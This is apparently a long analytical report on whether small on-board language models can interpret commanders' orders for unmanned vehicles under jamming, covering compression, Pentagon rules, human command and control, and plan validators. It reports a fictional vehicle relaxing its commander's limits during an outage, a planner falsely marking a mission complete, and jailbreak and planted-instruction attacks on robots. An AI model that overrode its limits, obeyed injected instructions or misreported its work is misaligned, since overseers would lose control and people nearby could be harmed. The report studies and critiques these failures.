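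An engineer could fix part of this by generating orders in which the ridge road is the quickest route but the commander wants to avoid it. Software can check the answers, as it did for Xu's team. Cases in which the valley has closed and the choice depends on how to interpret "if possible" are harder to generate, because software can't determine the right answer. A person who understands such orders would have to supply it, perhaps hundreds of times, and PRISM's main attraction is that it needs almost no such work.

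Enforcing explicit limits doesn't have to depend on training, because a plan validator on the vehicle can reject any plan that breaks one and prompt the model to try again. When Xu and colleagues added up to three rounds of this checking to an 8-billion-parameter model, its final success rate rose from 74.0% to 77.5%, and no plan that broke a limit got through. Training helped mainly by making the first draft right more often.

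### Storing the model in fewer bits

A distilled model usually also needs quantization to fit comfortably on the vehicle. PRISM's models take up less than 5 GB, while 3 billion parameters at sixteen bits would take up about 6 GB, so the team presumably quantized them.

Most of the evidence on instruction-following comes from IFEval, a test of 541 requests with instructions that software can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets. Under the strict score, an answer passes only if it meets every instruction in the request. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on more than 35 compressed models. Some had weights stored in four bits, and others had been pruned, which removes some weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) instead tested storing the model's working memory (the key-value cache) in fewer bits while leaving the weights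 unchanged.

| Model | Change | Strict score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Weights in 4 bits | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 16 billion parameters | Weights in 4 bits | 43.1% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half the weights removed | 74.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Working memory in 8 bits | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Working memory in 6 bits | 69.5% | 16.8% |

Four-bit weights are usually safe by this measure, with exceptions such as the DeepSeek model. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) similarly found that Llama-3.1-8B scored between 79 and 80 in several formats of three to five bits. Two bits is riskier for small models. In *Unifying Block-wise PTQ and Distillation-based QAT for Progressive Quantization* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B scored about 20 with two of the methods tested and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Scores for mixture-of-experts models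 may drop less. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that one fell only from 28.3 to 24.4 at two bits, although 28.3 was already low.

Engineers are more likely to overlook the drop from shrinking the model's working memory, or cache, because a long map makes the cache large and gives them a reason to shrink it. An engineer who had found four-bit weights harmless could easily assume that an eight-bit cache was harmless too.

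A compressed model also tends to fail on combinations of instructions before it fails on single ones. With half its weights removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept 64% of its score on individual instructions but only 53% of its score on whole requests. A model must get every clause of a three-clause order right, so one that still seems to handle each clause by itself may fail on the whole order.

Four-bit weights reduce performance more on tasks that resemble a vehicle's work than on IFEval, which mostly checks the form of an answer. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, found that four-bit weights lowered performance by 1% to 3% on calling software tools and laying out workflows, and by 10% to 15% on longer tasks in simulated settings, where a model had to act, see the result and act again. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found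 that four-bit models were worse at retrieving facts from long inputs. For a vehicle, such a fact could be the one closed road in a long description of a map.

Larger models tend to tolerate four-bit quantization better than smaller ones, according to *Towards Green AI* (2026). *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in models that reason at length before they answer. At four bits, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost a lot of accuracy on competition mathematics, while the 30-billion-parameter version lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tests.

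Compressing a model can make it less cautious without noticeably changing the quality of its text. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured how often models refuse harmful requests. Two popular four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 23 and 21 percentage points, while its text quality hardly changed. Another four-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 points in each of the six models tested. Refusing a harmful request is different from respecting a commander's limit, but both are restraints added by training. *UniComp* (2026) likewise found that a compressed model's performance was a poor guide to its reliability, and that distillation preserved reliability less predictably than quantization did.

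For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at four-bit precision tends to outperform a smaller one at sixteen-bit precision. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found this with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### Small models in late 2026

Small models have improved considerably since PRISM's 2024 Llama. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 models on multi-step data-processing jobs. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% at sixteen-bit precision and 80.0% at four-bit precision. The four-bit version needed about 6.5 GB and was more accurate, smaller and faster than the 4-billion-parameter model at sixteen bits. It is too large for an 8 GB computer that also runs camera software, but a 16 GB one could probably hold it.

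Newer distilled planners can beat much larger models on the tasks they are trained for. With the full *SLoSa* method, which adds a stage of trial and error scored by the checking software, four-bit models of 4 to 14 billion parameters solved 70.5% to 76.0% of the puzzles, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The small models took about 16 to 22 seconds per plan on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is fast enough at the bridge.

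But the comparison favored the small models, which had trained on the same four kinds of puzzle, while the large ones had only a prompt and had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The large models almost never broke a stated limit. They mostly failed by choosing actions that weren't possible at that moment, such as using a tool the robot had not picked up. None of the three small models solved any puzzles before training, two of them because almost all their answers were in the wrong format. So a small model can become very good at a narrow, familiar kind of problem, but these results don't show that it can handle an order that departs from its training. Even the puzzles written in ordinary language came from templates, which are far more regular than a commander's speech.

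Even large models are sensitive to wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) made close variants of IFEval's requests by rephrasing them or changing small details. The best open model met 92.1% of the original requests, but handled all ten versions correctly for only 71.0% of them. The weakest one listed fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Some drop is inevitable, because ten correct answers are harder to get than one. Even so, a commander should get the same plan from "stay off the ridge unless you have to" as from "avoid the ridge road if possible", and a small model is more likely to treat the two orders differently.

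Some of the newest models for drones that follow spoken-style instructions don't yet run on board. The model in *UAV-Flow++* (2026), published in November, completed 93% of 273 short simulated manoeuvres. It relies heavily on a ground station's computer and a radio link for rapid control, and its developers list distillation and quantization as future work.

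## Deciding what the vehicle may interpret alone

Even if a small model interprets most orders correctly, someone has to decide whether the vehicle may act on the model's interpretation when nobody can check it. Governments have written rules on this mainly for weapons. The most important of these rules doesn't cover the blood delivery, but together they still show where officials expect a person to decide.

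### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, as well as less autonomous ones. Their design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

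A weapon must also complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions." If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. During an outage it can't obtain input, so it has to end the engagement.

The 2023 text has no separate clause on lost communications. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in its definition of failure, in a long list that includes software errors and decoys. Developers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures and test their systems against realistic countermeasures. The department therefore expects them to plan for jamming, but prescribes no lost-link behaviour beyond the general duty to stop or ask.

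These rules don't cover the blood delivery, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. Mounting a weapon on the truck would bring it under them. An unarmed scouting drone is also excluded, but it is harder to say whether the purpose of the rules applies to it. Corbett's Modern War Institute article calls non-lethal missions "less of a problem", but the reconnaissance drone in its example sends back coordinates that would probably lead another unit to fire. A drone that photographs a bridge for a medical truck doesn't raise this difficulty.

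The directive's review procedure would also be useful for unarmed vehicles. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and before fielding, and again if the algorithms, missions or operating environment change substantially. An engineer who replaces the truck's model with a newly distilled one has changed the part that interprets the commander's order. The Pentagon can waive its reviews for urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged it to limit those waivers and make the reviews transparent.

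### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is probably still in force, but a replacement is overdue. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that version as the latest in March. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews thereafter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

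The human-judgment requirement may already be weaker in practice. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" it. The wording is still in the 2023 directive, so until the revision appears, it is unclear how much weight a programme office would give the requirement.

### Standards that could reach an unarmed truck

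NSPM-11 applies much more widely than the directive. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be robust and controllable, among other things. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed."

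A vehicle can meet both standards while its link works, but in an outage the standards conflict. An on-board model that finds a way past the broken bridge makes the vehicle more robust, but nobody can monitor or correct what it does. A vehicle that stops and waits is no easier to monitor, but it does much less that might need correcting. The memorandum doesn't rank the two standards, and its wording is about how people design systems, so an official could reasonably argue that a vehicle with a good stop command is "controllable" even while jamming blocks the command.

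Two bills from June would put more weight on control. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) refers to a human's ability "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force." It defines force as kinetic military force against a target, whether lethal or not, so driving blood up a valley would not count. A second bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a means for people to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It would also have the Pentagon sort AI capabilities, not only weapons, by the level of human judgment needed to limit risks to its personnel and to civilians. That could well include the blood truck, in which case someone would have to decide whether a stop button that doesn't work under jamming is a "means for human intervention".

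The relevant international talks, held among government experts at the United Nations in Geneva, also concern lethal autonomous weapons rather than deliveries. For years the debate centred on "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues, citing a 2025 UN document, report that the group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term many campaigners prefer. "Context-appropriate" means that a person may need to keep closer control in a town than on open water. But the phrase is negotiating language, not treaty law, and it doesn't by itself settle whether limits agreed before departure count as control once the link is gone.

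### Command or control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong standard. They define meaningful human control as supervision in which an operator can see what a system is doing and intervene directly. Drawing on earlier reviews, they list four usual requirements for it: trained operators, the ability to intervene in time, thorough testing for predictable behaviour, and clear accountability. An outage removes only the ability to intervene, but that is what most people mean by control.

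Their alternative, "meaningful human command", in effect applies mission command to a machine. The commander states the intent and sets bounds on area, time, actions and priorities. The vehicle gives a back-brief, leaves, and makes its own decisions within those bounds. People trained, tested and certified it for that kind of mission months earlier.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that building an autonomous vehicle and then restricting it to what an operator can supervise from moment to moment is self-defeating, and that constant supervision depends on a link an adversary can jam. They also argue that armies don't normally assign responsibility according to who was at the controls. A commander who sends a driver up the valley answers for that decision, even if the driver is out of contact for hours. They therefore reject the idea that autonomy leaves an "accountability gap", since a chain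 of people always made the decisions that led to the machine's use.

The last argument is the strongest, but it settles who is responsible for a mistake, not how likely the vehicle is to make one. On that question, the paper relies heavily on its own fictional story of a casualty evacuation. After working through the story, Hepworth and colleagues raise their ratings of whether intent and orders apply to machines from "Yes and No" to "Yes", and the rating for initiative to "Yes (functionally bounded)", but a story can't show that a real vehicle would interpret intent well.

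The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who used it somewhat differently. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents patients write to say what treatment they want if they become unable to speak. The approach shares its main weakness with those documents. Patients write them without knowing which illness they will have, and doctors sometimes find that nothing in them fits the case.

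Defenders of human control can make the same objection to the vehicle's bounds. Suppose flooding has destroyed the valley bridge, and stranded villagers wave the truck down for help. The commander approved a route, a deadline and a fallback road, but never thought about villagers. Stopping might lead to the patient's death and draw attention to the truck, while driving on might leave someone else to die. A commander on the radio could weigh these risks, but the approval given that morning doesn't cover the decision, however carefully the vehicle restated the order.

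The evacuation story adds another reason for doubt. At first the vehicle uses its freedom well, slowing down to raise less dust because the extra 2% to 3% of travel time is within its limit. Then it needs a detour beyond the limit, and its message doesn't get through. Hepworth and colleagues have it respond by relaxing the commander's constraints, which they call a "failsafe" mode at a higher level of autonomy. The limit therefore gives way once the commander can't enforce it. The directive on weapons instead requires a weapon to stop if it can't stay within its operators' intentions and can't reach them.

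The different defaults make some sense, because holding fire is usually recoverable, whereas a casualty left on a blocked track may die. The blood delivery resembles the casualty evacuation in this respect, which is a fair reason not to copy the weapons rule in full. But it doesn't justify letting the vehicle decide which constraints to relax. Before departure, the commander could say that if contact fails, the vehicle may exceed the time limit but must still follow the concealment rule.

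Ramos (2026) draws on experience to argue for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009 Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in one place. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that AI matches patterns but does not judge, and that close ground combat depends on judging context, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

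The story is an odd basis for the argument, because a well-informed human with working radios made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions, and objects only to letting it make lethal decisions. The story better supports a point about responsibility. Ramos told the commander at once whose decision it had been. No model can do that in any useful sense, so if a vehicle misreads its order during an outage, the person who approved its bounds must answer for the result. That person should therefore be able to foresee roughly what those bounds allow.

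In a total outage, nobody controls the vehicle in the ordinary sense. A truck set to stop when it loses contact is also following a decision that someone made in advance, and that person didn't foresee the villagers either. But most people can imagine how stopping might go wrong, and it is much harder to imagine everything a language model might do when told to "use your judgment, but stay within the intent". Narrow bounds, such as a choice between two named roads, are closer to stopping than to open-ended judgment, and a defender of human control could accept many of them.

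### Where the AI companies stopped

The companies in the Pentagon's Orchestrator contest set limits that mostly concerned weapons. OpenAI partnered with two defence technology companies that the Pentagon selected. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two unnamed people said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

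Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal during its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, describes a plan for Claude to translate spoken orders and coordinate fleets, but not to make autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. People would be able to monitor the system and shut it down. The Pentagon did not select the proposal.

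Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the review caused the withdrawal.

Translating an order such as "hold position" is more or less clerical, but to translate "avoid the ridge road if possible", the model has to decide what the commander would accept. OpenAI's reported limit of "only translating" keeps its model away from weapons but still lets it make judgments. That may be fine while the link is up, since the commander can correct the result. If the model re-interpreted an order during an outage, it would be making the decision itself, even though it would still, in a sense, be translating a command.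 Anthropic's reported safeguard of monitoring and shutdown depends on the link even more directly.

A company's limits may also not last. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. In its memorandum, the White House then told agencies to prevent companies from disabling or restricting AI systems the military depends on. A company can still decline to take part, as Google did, but a commander shouldn't count on the vendor to decide what a truck may do under jamming.

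### How long is it worth waiting?

For ordinary choices, such as which road to take, the commander can weigh the risk of a misreading against the harm from delay. The following rule and its numbers are invented for illustration.

At the bridge, the vehicle can act on its own re-interpretation now or wait until the link returns and someone at the command post reviews a new plan. Let

- qv be the chance that the on-board model misreads the order,
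- qg be the chance that a misreading remains after review at the command post,
- H be the harm a misreading would do,
- c be the cost of each minute of waiting,
- T be the expected wait in minutes.

Acting now has an expected cost of qv × H. Waiting has an expected cost of qg × H + c × T. The vehicle should re-interpret the order itself if acting now costs less, which means

(qv − qg) × H < c × T

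The left side is the value of review, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it. Dividing the left side by c gives the break-even wait, the expected wait at which the two choices are equally good.

Suppose the on-board model misreads 10% of such orders, and review reduces this to 2%. Let the harm of an ordinary minute's delay be one unit, so c = 1. If a misreading is as harmful as 500 minutes of delay, the break-even wait is 0.08 × 500 = 40 minutes. If a misreading is a hundred times more harmful than that, the break-even wait is 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days.

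The penalty for waiting also changes during the trip. Before 16:50 the truck can wait and still arrive by dark, so the penalty is small, perhaps 0.1 per minute for the risk of sitting beside a bridge. After 16:50, every minute of waiting delays the blood further past dark.

| Decision | H | c | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two roads that are both out of sight, at an ordinary cost of delay | 500 | 1 | 40 minutes |
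| The same choice before 16:50 | 500 | 0.1 | 400 minutes |
| The same choice after 16:50 | 500 | 10 | 4 minutes |
| Take a road that might reveal the aid post, at an ordinary cost of delay | 50,000 | 1 | 4,000 minutes |
| The same choice after 16:50 | 50,000 | 10 | 400 minutes |

For a simple route choice, the truck should wait while it has time to spare, then decide for itself unless it expects to regain contact within minutes. If the choice might reveal the aid post, the truck should not decide alone in any outage of ordinary length. Even an outage like Starlink's, which lasted two and a half hours, would be well short of the 400 minutes in the last row.

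The ridge road could belong in either half of the table, because the order doesn't say whether the problem is its surface or its visibility. A model that made its own estimate of H would be relying on the same interpretation that the rule is supposed to test. A person should therefore categorize each foreseeable decision before departure. The second Senate bill proposes a rough version of this without the arithmetic, sorting AI capabilities by the human judgment they need.

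### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Nobody knows the error rates well. If an engineer tests the on-board model on 20 realistic orders and it misreads two, the measured rate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With H = 500 and c = 1, the break-even wait could be from zero to about two and a half hours. The real rate at the bridge is probably towards the high end of that range, because the vehicle re-interprets an order only when something unusual has happened.

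The rate after review is uncertain too. If a hurried officer approves whatever the model proposes, qg is close to qv and there is little reason to wait for a review. But contact can also bring news, such as a cancellation. If 5% of orders change during an outage, the chance that acting alone is wrong rises by five percentage points, and the first break-even wait rises from 40 minutes to 65.

The expected wait is harder still, because it changes as the vehicle waits. Suppose 80% of outages in the valley last 5 minutes and the rest last 150. The average is 34 minutes, which is under the 40-minute break-even, so under the rule the truck should wait. But if the link is still down after five minutes, the outage must be a long one with 145 minutes left, and the truck should act. The best plan from the start is therefore to wait five minutes and act if the link is still down. Its expected loss,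 on top of the errors that remain after review, is 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 units, compared with 40 for acting at once and 34 for waiting until the link returns.

Real outages vary in length, and the people doing the jamming can affect how long they last. Someone who learned that the truck takes the ridge road after waiting a certain time could keep jamming until it did. A rule based on waiting time therefore gives an adversary some influence over when the vehicle starts deciding for itself.

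The most serious problem is that, under the rule, a long enough delay can justify anything. In the last row of the table, the truck could risk revealing the aid post if it expected to wait seven hours. Raising H to a million only moves the threshold, and the commander presumably didn't mean "do not reveal the post unless the delay gets long enough". The rule also adds up harms to different people as if they fell on one person. A risky shortcut benefits the patient, but most of the risk falls on the medics and other patients at the post, who have no say in the decision.

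Some limits should therefore stay out of the calculation. Before departure, a person can mark the stretches of road from which a vehicle might lead observers to the post, and the plan validator can reject any route that uses them, whatever the model concludes about the order. This method is only as reliable as the marking, and it may leave the truck with no permitted route, so that it has to hold or bring the blood back while a patient needs it. The commander should accept that possibility when setting the limit, because nobody will be able to reconsider the limit during the outage.

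## Dividing interpretation between command post and vehicle

An engineer can split interpretation between the command post and the vehicle. A large model at the command post can interpret the order while people are there to check the result, and the vehicle can carry enough of that result to keep going when the link fails. In *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of software that assigns work to drones, Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) list model placement among the ways to split up a large mission. In their view, the main design question is how to divide the work and then reconnect the parts.

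| Arrangement | What crosses the link | Who reviews what | In an outage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored branches: the ground-station model writes a plan with contingencies, and the vehicle carries no language model | The plan and its branches, then short reports and updates | A person approves every branch | Conventional software picks a branch or holds | No branch fits, or a false reading triggers one |
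| Bounded re-planning: a small on-board model handles cases that no branch covers | The same, plus the approved bounds and the reasons behind the order | A person approves the branches and bounds, but only the plan validator checks a new plan | The vehicle uses a branch if one fits, and otherwise the model | The model writes a valid plan that misses the purpose |
| Large model tasking small ones: each vehicle's model interprets its own task | Tasks in words, and frequent status reports | A person approves the overall plan, but not each small model's reading of its task | Each vehicle works from its last task | A small model misreads the large one, or vehicles work against each other |
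| Shared host: a larger vehicle runs the model for several small ones | Orders and reports on the long link, pictures and tasks on short ones | A person approves the first plan, and the host's validator checks later ones | The group carries on while its short links work | The small vehicles lose their interpreter if the host breaks down |
| Fully on board: the vehicle interprets the order from the start | The order, and a back-brief if the link allows | A person hears the back-brief, if anyone is in contact | The vehicle re-interprets the order as needed | A small model misreads the order at the outset |

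### Stored branches

With stored branches, all the language processing happens at the command post. The ground-station model turns the order into a structured plan and adds contingencies, each with a condition that ordinary software can test, such as "valley road blocked" or "battery below 30%". The commander hears these branches in the back-brief along with the main plan. The package is probably a few kilobytes, so the command post can replace a branch mid-trip even over a badly jammed link.

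The vehicle has no language model that could misread its instructions. Defense One (2026) quotes researchers who say that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", while a system built on AI agents can. The truck is also fairly predictable. If contact fails, an officer with the list of branches can work out that a truck facing a blocked valley will leave for the ridge at 16:50, and can keep other vehicles off that road.

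A test in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* supports keeping the mission in conventional software. A script with no language model handed a 37.8-minute simulated flight to a server on the ground, which completed it even though the script was cut off for four minutes. When a language model supervised long missions, only three of nine passed. But the lost connection was between the script and the server, so the test doesn't cover jamming of the radio link to the aircraft.

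A thorough plan needs many branches. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and ten in 1,024. Reviewing 32 branches at three minutes each would take the commander more than an hour and a half. Many combinations call for the same response, so a good staff can merge most of them, but some will still be missing from the plan when the truck leaves.

### Re-planning within approved bounds

Bounded re-planning keeps the branches and adds a small on-board model for situations they don't cover. The commander approves the bounds in advance. For the blood delivery, the bounds might allow five named roads, arrival as late as 18:00 if contact has failed, and holding or returning at any time. They might also keep the drone 500 metres away from the post and put concealment ahead of speed.

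The model shouldn't replace a branch that fits, because a person approved that branch and nobody has seen the model's replacement.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues built a narrower version for ships in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025). When something unusual appears, such as a vessel on fire, a model that reads images picks a short manoeuvre from a numbered set or holds position. Conventional software has already checked that each manoeuvre stays in open water, and an operator can take over with a joystick at any moment.

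The design follows a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, under which a ship's navigation system may not change the voyage plan without approval. Under the same rule, a truck couldn't choose the ridge road itself and would have to wait at the bridge. The rule is reasonable for a ship whose operator will soon take over. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels suggesting that an operator can need more than 20 seconds to take over, whereas a jammed truck might wait for hours.

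The numbered list would suit the truck well. Route-planning software could propose the permitted routes, and the model would only have to pick one and give a reason. This would prevent the model from inventing a road, though it could still choose a poor route.

### The broken bridge under both arrangements

Suppose the commander explains before departure that the ridge road is too rough for fragile cargo at normal speed. The ground-station model writes a branch: if the valley road is blocked, the vehicle holds until 16:50 in case contact returns, then takes the ridge road slowly. The commander approves it.

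| Time | Event | Stored branches | Bounded re-planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The drone's picture shows the bridge down, and jamming has cut the link | Software deletes the bridge from the map, the branch applies, and the truck holds | The same |
| 16:50 | Still no contact | The truck takes the ridge road slowly | The same |
| 17:05 | A landslip blocks the ridge road | No branch fits, so the truck turns back with the blood | The model proposes a forest track on the approved list, and the validator accepts it |
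| 17:50 | | The truck is on its way back | The truck arrives 20 minutes after the original deadline, but before 18:00 |

Both arrangements handle the bridge equally well, and the language model on the truck does nothing until the landslip. If the staff had also planned for a landslip, the truck would have delivered the blood by following a stored branch. The on-board model therefore adds value only in cases the staff missed, and nobody is likely to have tested it on those cases.

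A branch can also apply when it shouldn't. If the image software misclassified a shadow as a gap in the bridge, the truck would take the rough road unnecessarily. The 50-minute wait at least gives the drone time for a second look.

A branch is harder to handle when its condition is met but the reason for it no longer holds. Suppose the drone sees people camped along the ridge, which the commander had assumed was empty. The valley is still blocked, so a truck with stored branches drives past them. An on-board model might recognise the problem, but if a fitting branch always takes precedence, the vehicle never consults the model. One compromise is to let the model flag a branch, which makes the truck hold, but not substitute its own plan, although every false flag would delay the blood delivery.

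### What a plan validator can check

Once the vehicle loses contact with the command post, only the plan validator checks what the model proposes, so the validator has to run on board. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes three checks in its planner. A syntax check confirms that each step uses an action the robot has, with the right kind of argument. A reachability check confirms that the current map has a path to the destination. The third check applies when a step leads into unmapped ground. The robot searches for a clear path towards the goal as it moves, and stops if it meets an obstacle.

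If the model has not produced a valid plan after a set number of attempts, SPINE prompts the user for a new task. During an outage the truck cannot reach the user, so it needs another last resort, such as holding position or returning.

The team tested the planner with and without validation while randomly deleting parts of the map. Validation mattered more as the map became less complete, because the language model tended to invent connections between places. At the river, the model might route the truck over a crossing that doesn't exist, and the reachability check would reject the plan. But the check depends on the map, so it will accept a route across the fallen bridge until other software deletes the bridge from the map.

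A vehicle may be able to reach a place that it must not enter. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks plans against written safety rules in two stages.

In the first stage, a separate language model that never sees the user's request reads the rules and the current map. It rewrites the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. A ban on the ridge road would become

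G ¬goto(ridge_road)

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". In the second stage, conventional software turns the formula into a state machine and runs the plan through it one step at a time. If the plan is goto(junction), goto(ridge_road), goto(aid_post), the second step breaks the rule. RoboGuard then rejects the plan and enforces the safe specification instead.

The team tested RoboGuard against prompts designed to trick a robot into harmful acts. In simulation, the most effective prompts succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and the robot could still do every harmless task. When attackers could see RoboGuard's internal state, they succeeded 5.2% of the time. These success rates are for hostile requests, so they don't show how often RoboGuard would catch an honest misreading of an order.

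The second stage has been proven to always produce a result that follows the formulas. The failures came from the first stage, when the language model wrote wrong or incomplete formulas. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attackers' success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

That stage used GPT-4o, so the tested version could not write new formulas during an outage. The command post could run the first stage before departure, which would also let a person check the formulas. But the formulas would then fit only the map as it was at that time. In one test on a real robot, RoboGuard had no rule about people until the robot saw someone and added them to its map. A small on-board model could update the formulas during the trip, though it might get them wrong.

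The model that writes the plan must not be able to switch the checks off. In *Agentic Harness*, a server's conventional geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross) blocked all 62 attempts by models to cross it. The server also prompted the model to confirm dangerous commands, but a model following a planted instruction confirmed one.

A validator catches a forbidden road because someone has written the ban down and the plan names the road. It may miss a misunderstood purpose. For example, the on-board model might interpret the order as "get the blood as close to the aid post as possible before dark." The truck would then drive to the river bank 300 metres from the post, stop on the wrong side of the river at 17:20 and report the delivery complete. The plan would still pass every check, because the truck used only permitted roads, met the deadline and kept the drone away from the post.

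Ravichandran and colleagues saw a similar mistake in simulation. When a user asked why communications were down, SPINE was supposed to inspect several towers, but it marked the mission complete after finding the first one damaged. The validator checks only the syntax of the action that ends a mission, so it could not catch the error.

An engineer could add a rule that a delivery counts only when someone at the post scans the package. This rule would catch the river-bank mistake and is well worth adding. But engineers can write rules only for mistakes they have thought of, and commanders state a purpose partly because they can't anticipate every mistake.

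### Spreading the models over several vehicles

The defence company Scout AI has built the clearest public example of a large model assigning tasks to smaller ones. According to TechSpot's summary of a WIRED report, a model with more than 100 billion parameters plans the mission and delegates parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and drones. The large model can run on a server or a local computer. Each smaller model acts as an independent agent and issues its own commands to the software that drives or flies its vehicle.

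Scout AI says in its announcement that the commander approves the plan before the system carries it out. The large model then assigns each vehicle its task in natural language, monitors progress and adjusts the plan. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that the system uses a vision-language-action model, which takes video and a text instruction as input and outputs commands for a robot.

When tasks are written in natural language, the large model interprets the commander's order, and then each vehicle's small model interprets the task the large model wrote. The commander's approval covers only the first interpretation. Suppose, for illustration, that the approved plan is wrong 2% of the time, each small model misreads its task 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. A truck and a drone would then both do what the commander meant about 88% of the time, and five vehicles would all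 do so about 76% of the time. The chance of at least one misreading grows with every vehicle added.

Sending each vehicle a structured task along with the commander's words would avoid much of this. The small model would then need to interpret the words only if the task stopped making sense.

In an outage, a vehicle in such a system would have to work from the last task it received. A drone assigned to "scout the valley road" could carry on scouting, but it would have no information about why the road mattered unless the large model had included the rest of the order. That would add only a few kilobytes to the message, but anyone who captured the drone could then read the order.

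A shared host avoids the second reading because one model plans for the whole group. In the blood delivery, the truck would be the host and send the drone simple tasks over their short link. Ravichandran and colleagues have built a similar system, in which a drone maps an area from above and periodically sends the map to a ground robot. The robot uses the map to plan missions and adds its own descriptions.

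The group can still work together when the long link is down, and the short link is harder to jam because its signal arrives stronger. But if the truck breaks down, the drone also loses its interpreter, so it needs its own lost-link behaviour, such as landing somewhere out of sight.

Doing all the interpretation on the vehicle barely reduces the data sent over the link, because the structured plan from a ground-station model is about as short as the order itself. Wherever an order can get through, a plan usually can too. Doing the first interpretation on the vehicle also loses the larger model's skill when contact is still good enough to use it. This arrangement makes most sense when there is no command post with a suitable computer, for instance when a medic types an order directly into the truck. The medic can also hear the back-brief on the spot.

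### Keeping safe options open while a slow model reasons

A slow model is workable while a vehicle is parked, but a moving vehicle may pass the last place to turn around before the model answers.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem on a delivery drone. Its system, AESOP, quickly compares the drone's observations with records of earlier, normal flights. If the scene is too unfamiliar, it triggers a slower language model, which decides whether the drone should continue or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

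Meanwhile, the flight controller plans a path to each fallback. It keeps the paths identical for the longest time the language model might take to answer, so the drone can follow the shared part without committing to any of them. In practice the drone usually slows down. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the model answers within the allowed time, the drone can still reach whichever fallback it picks.

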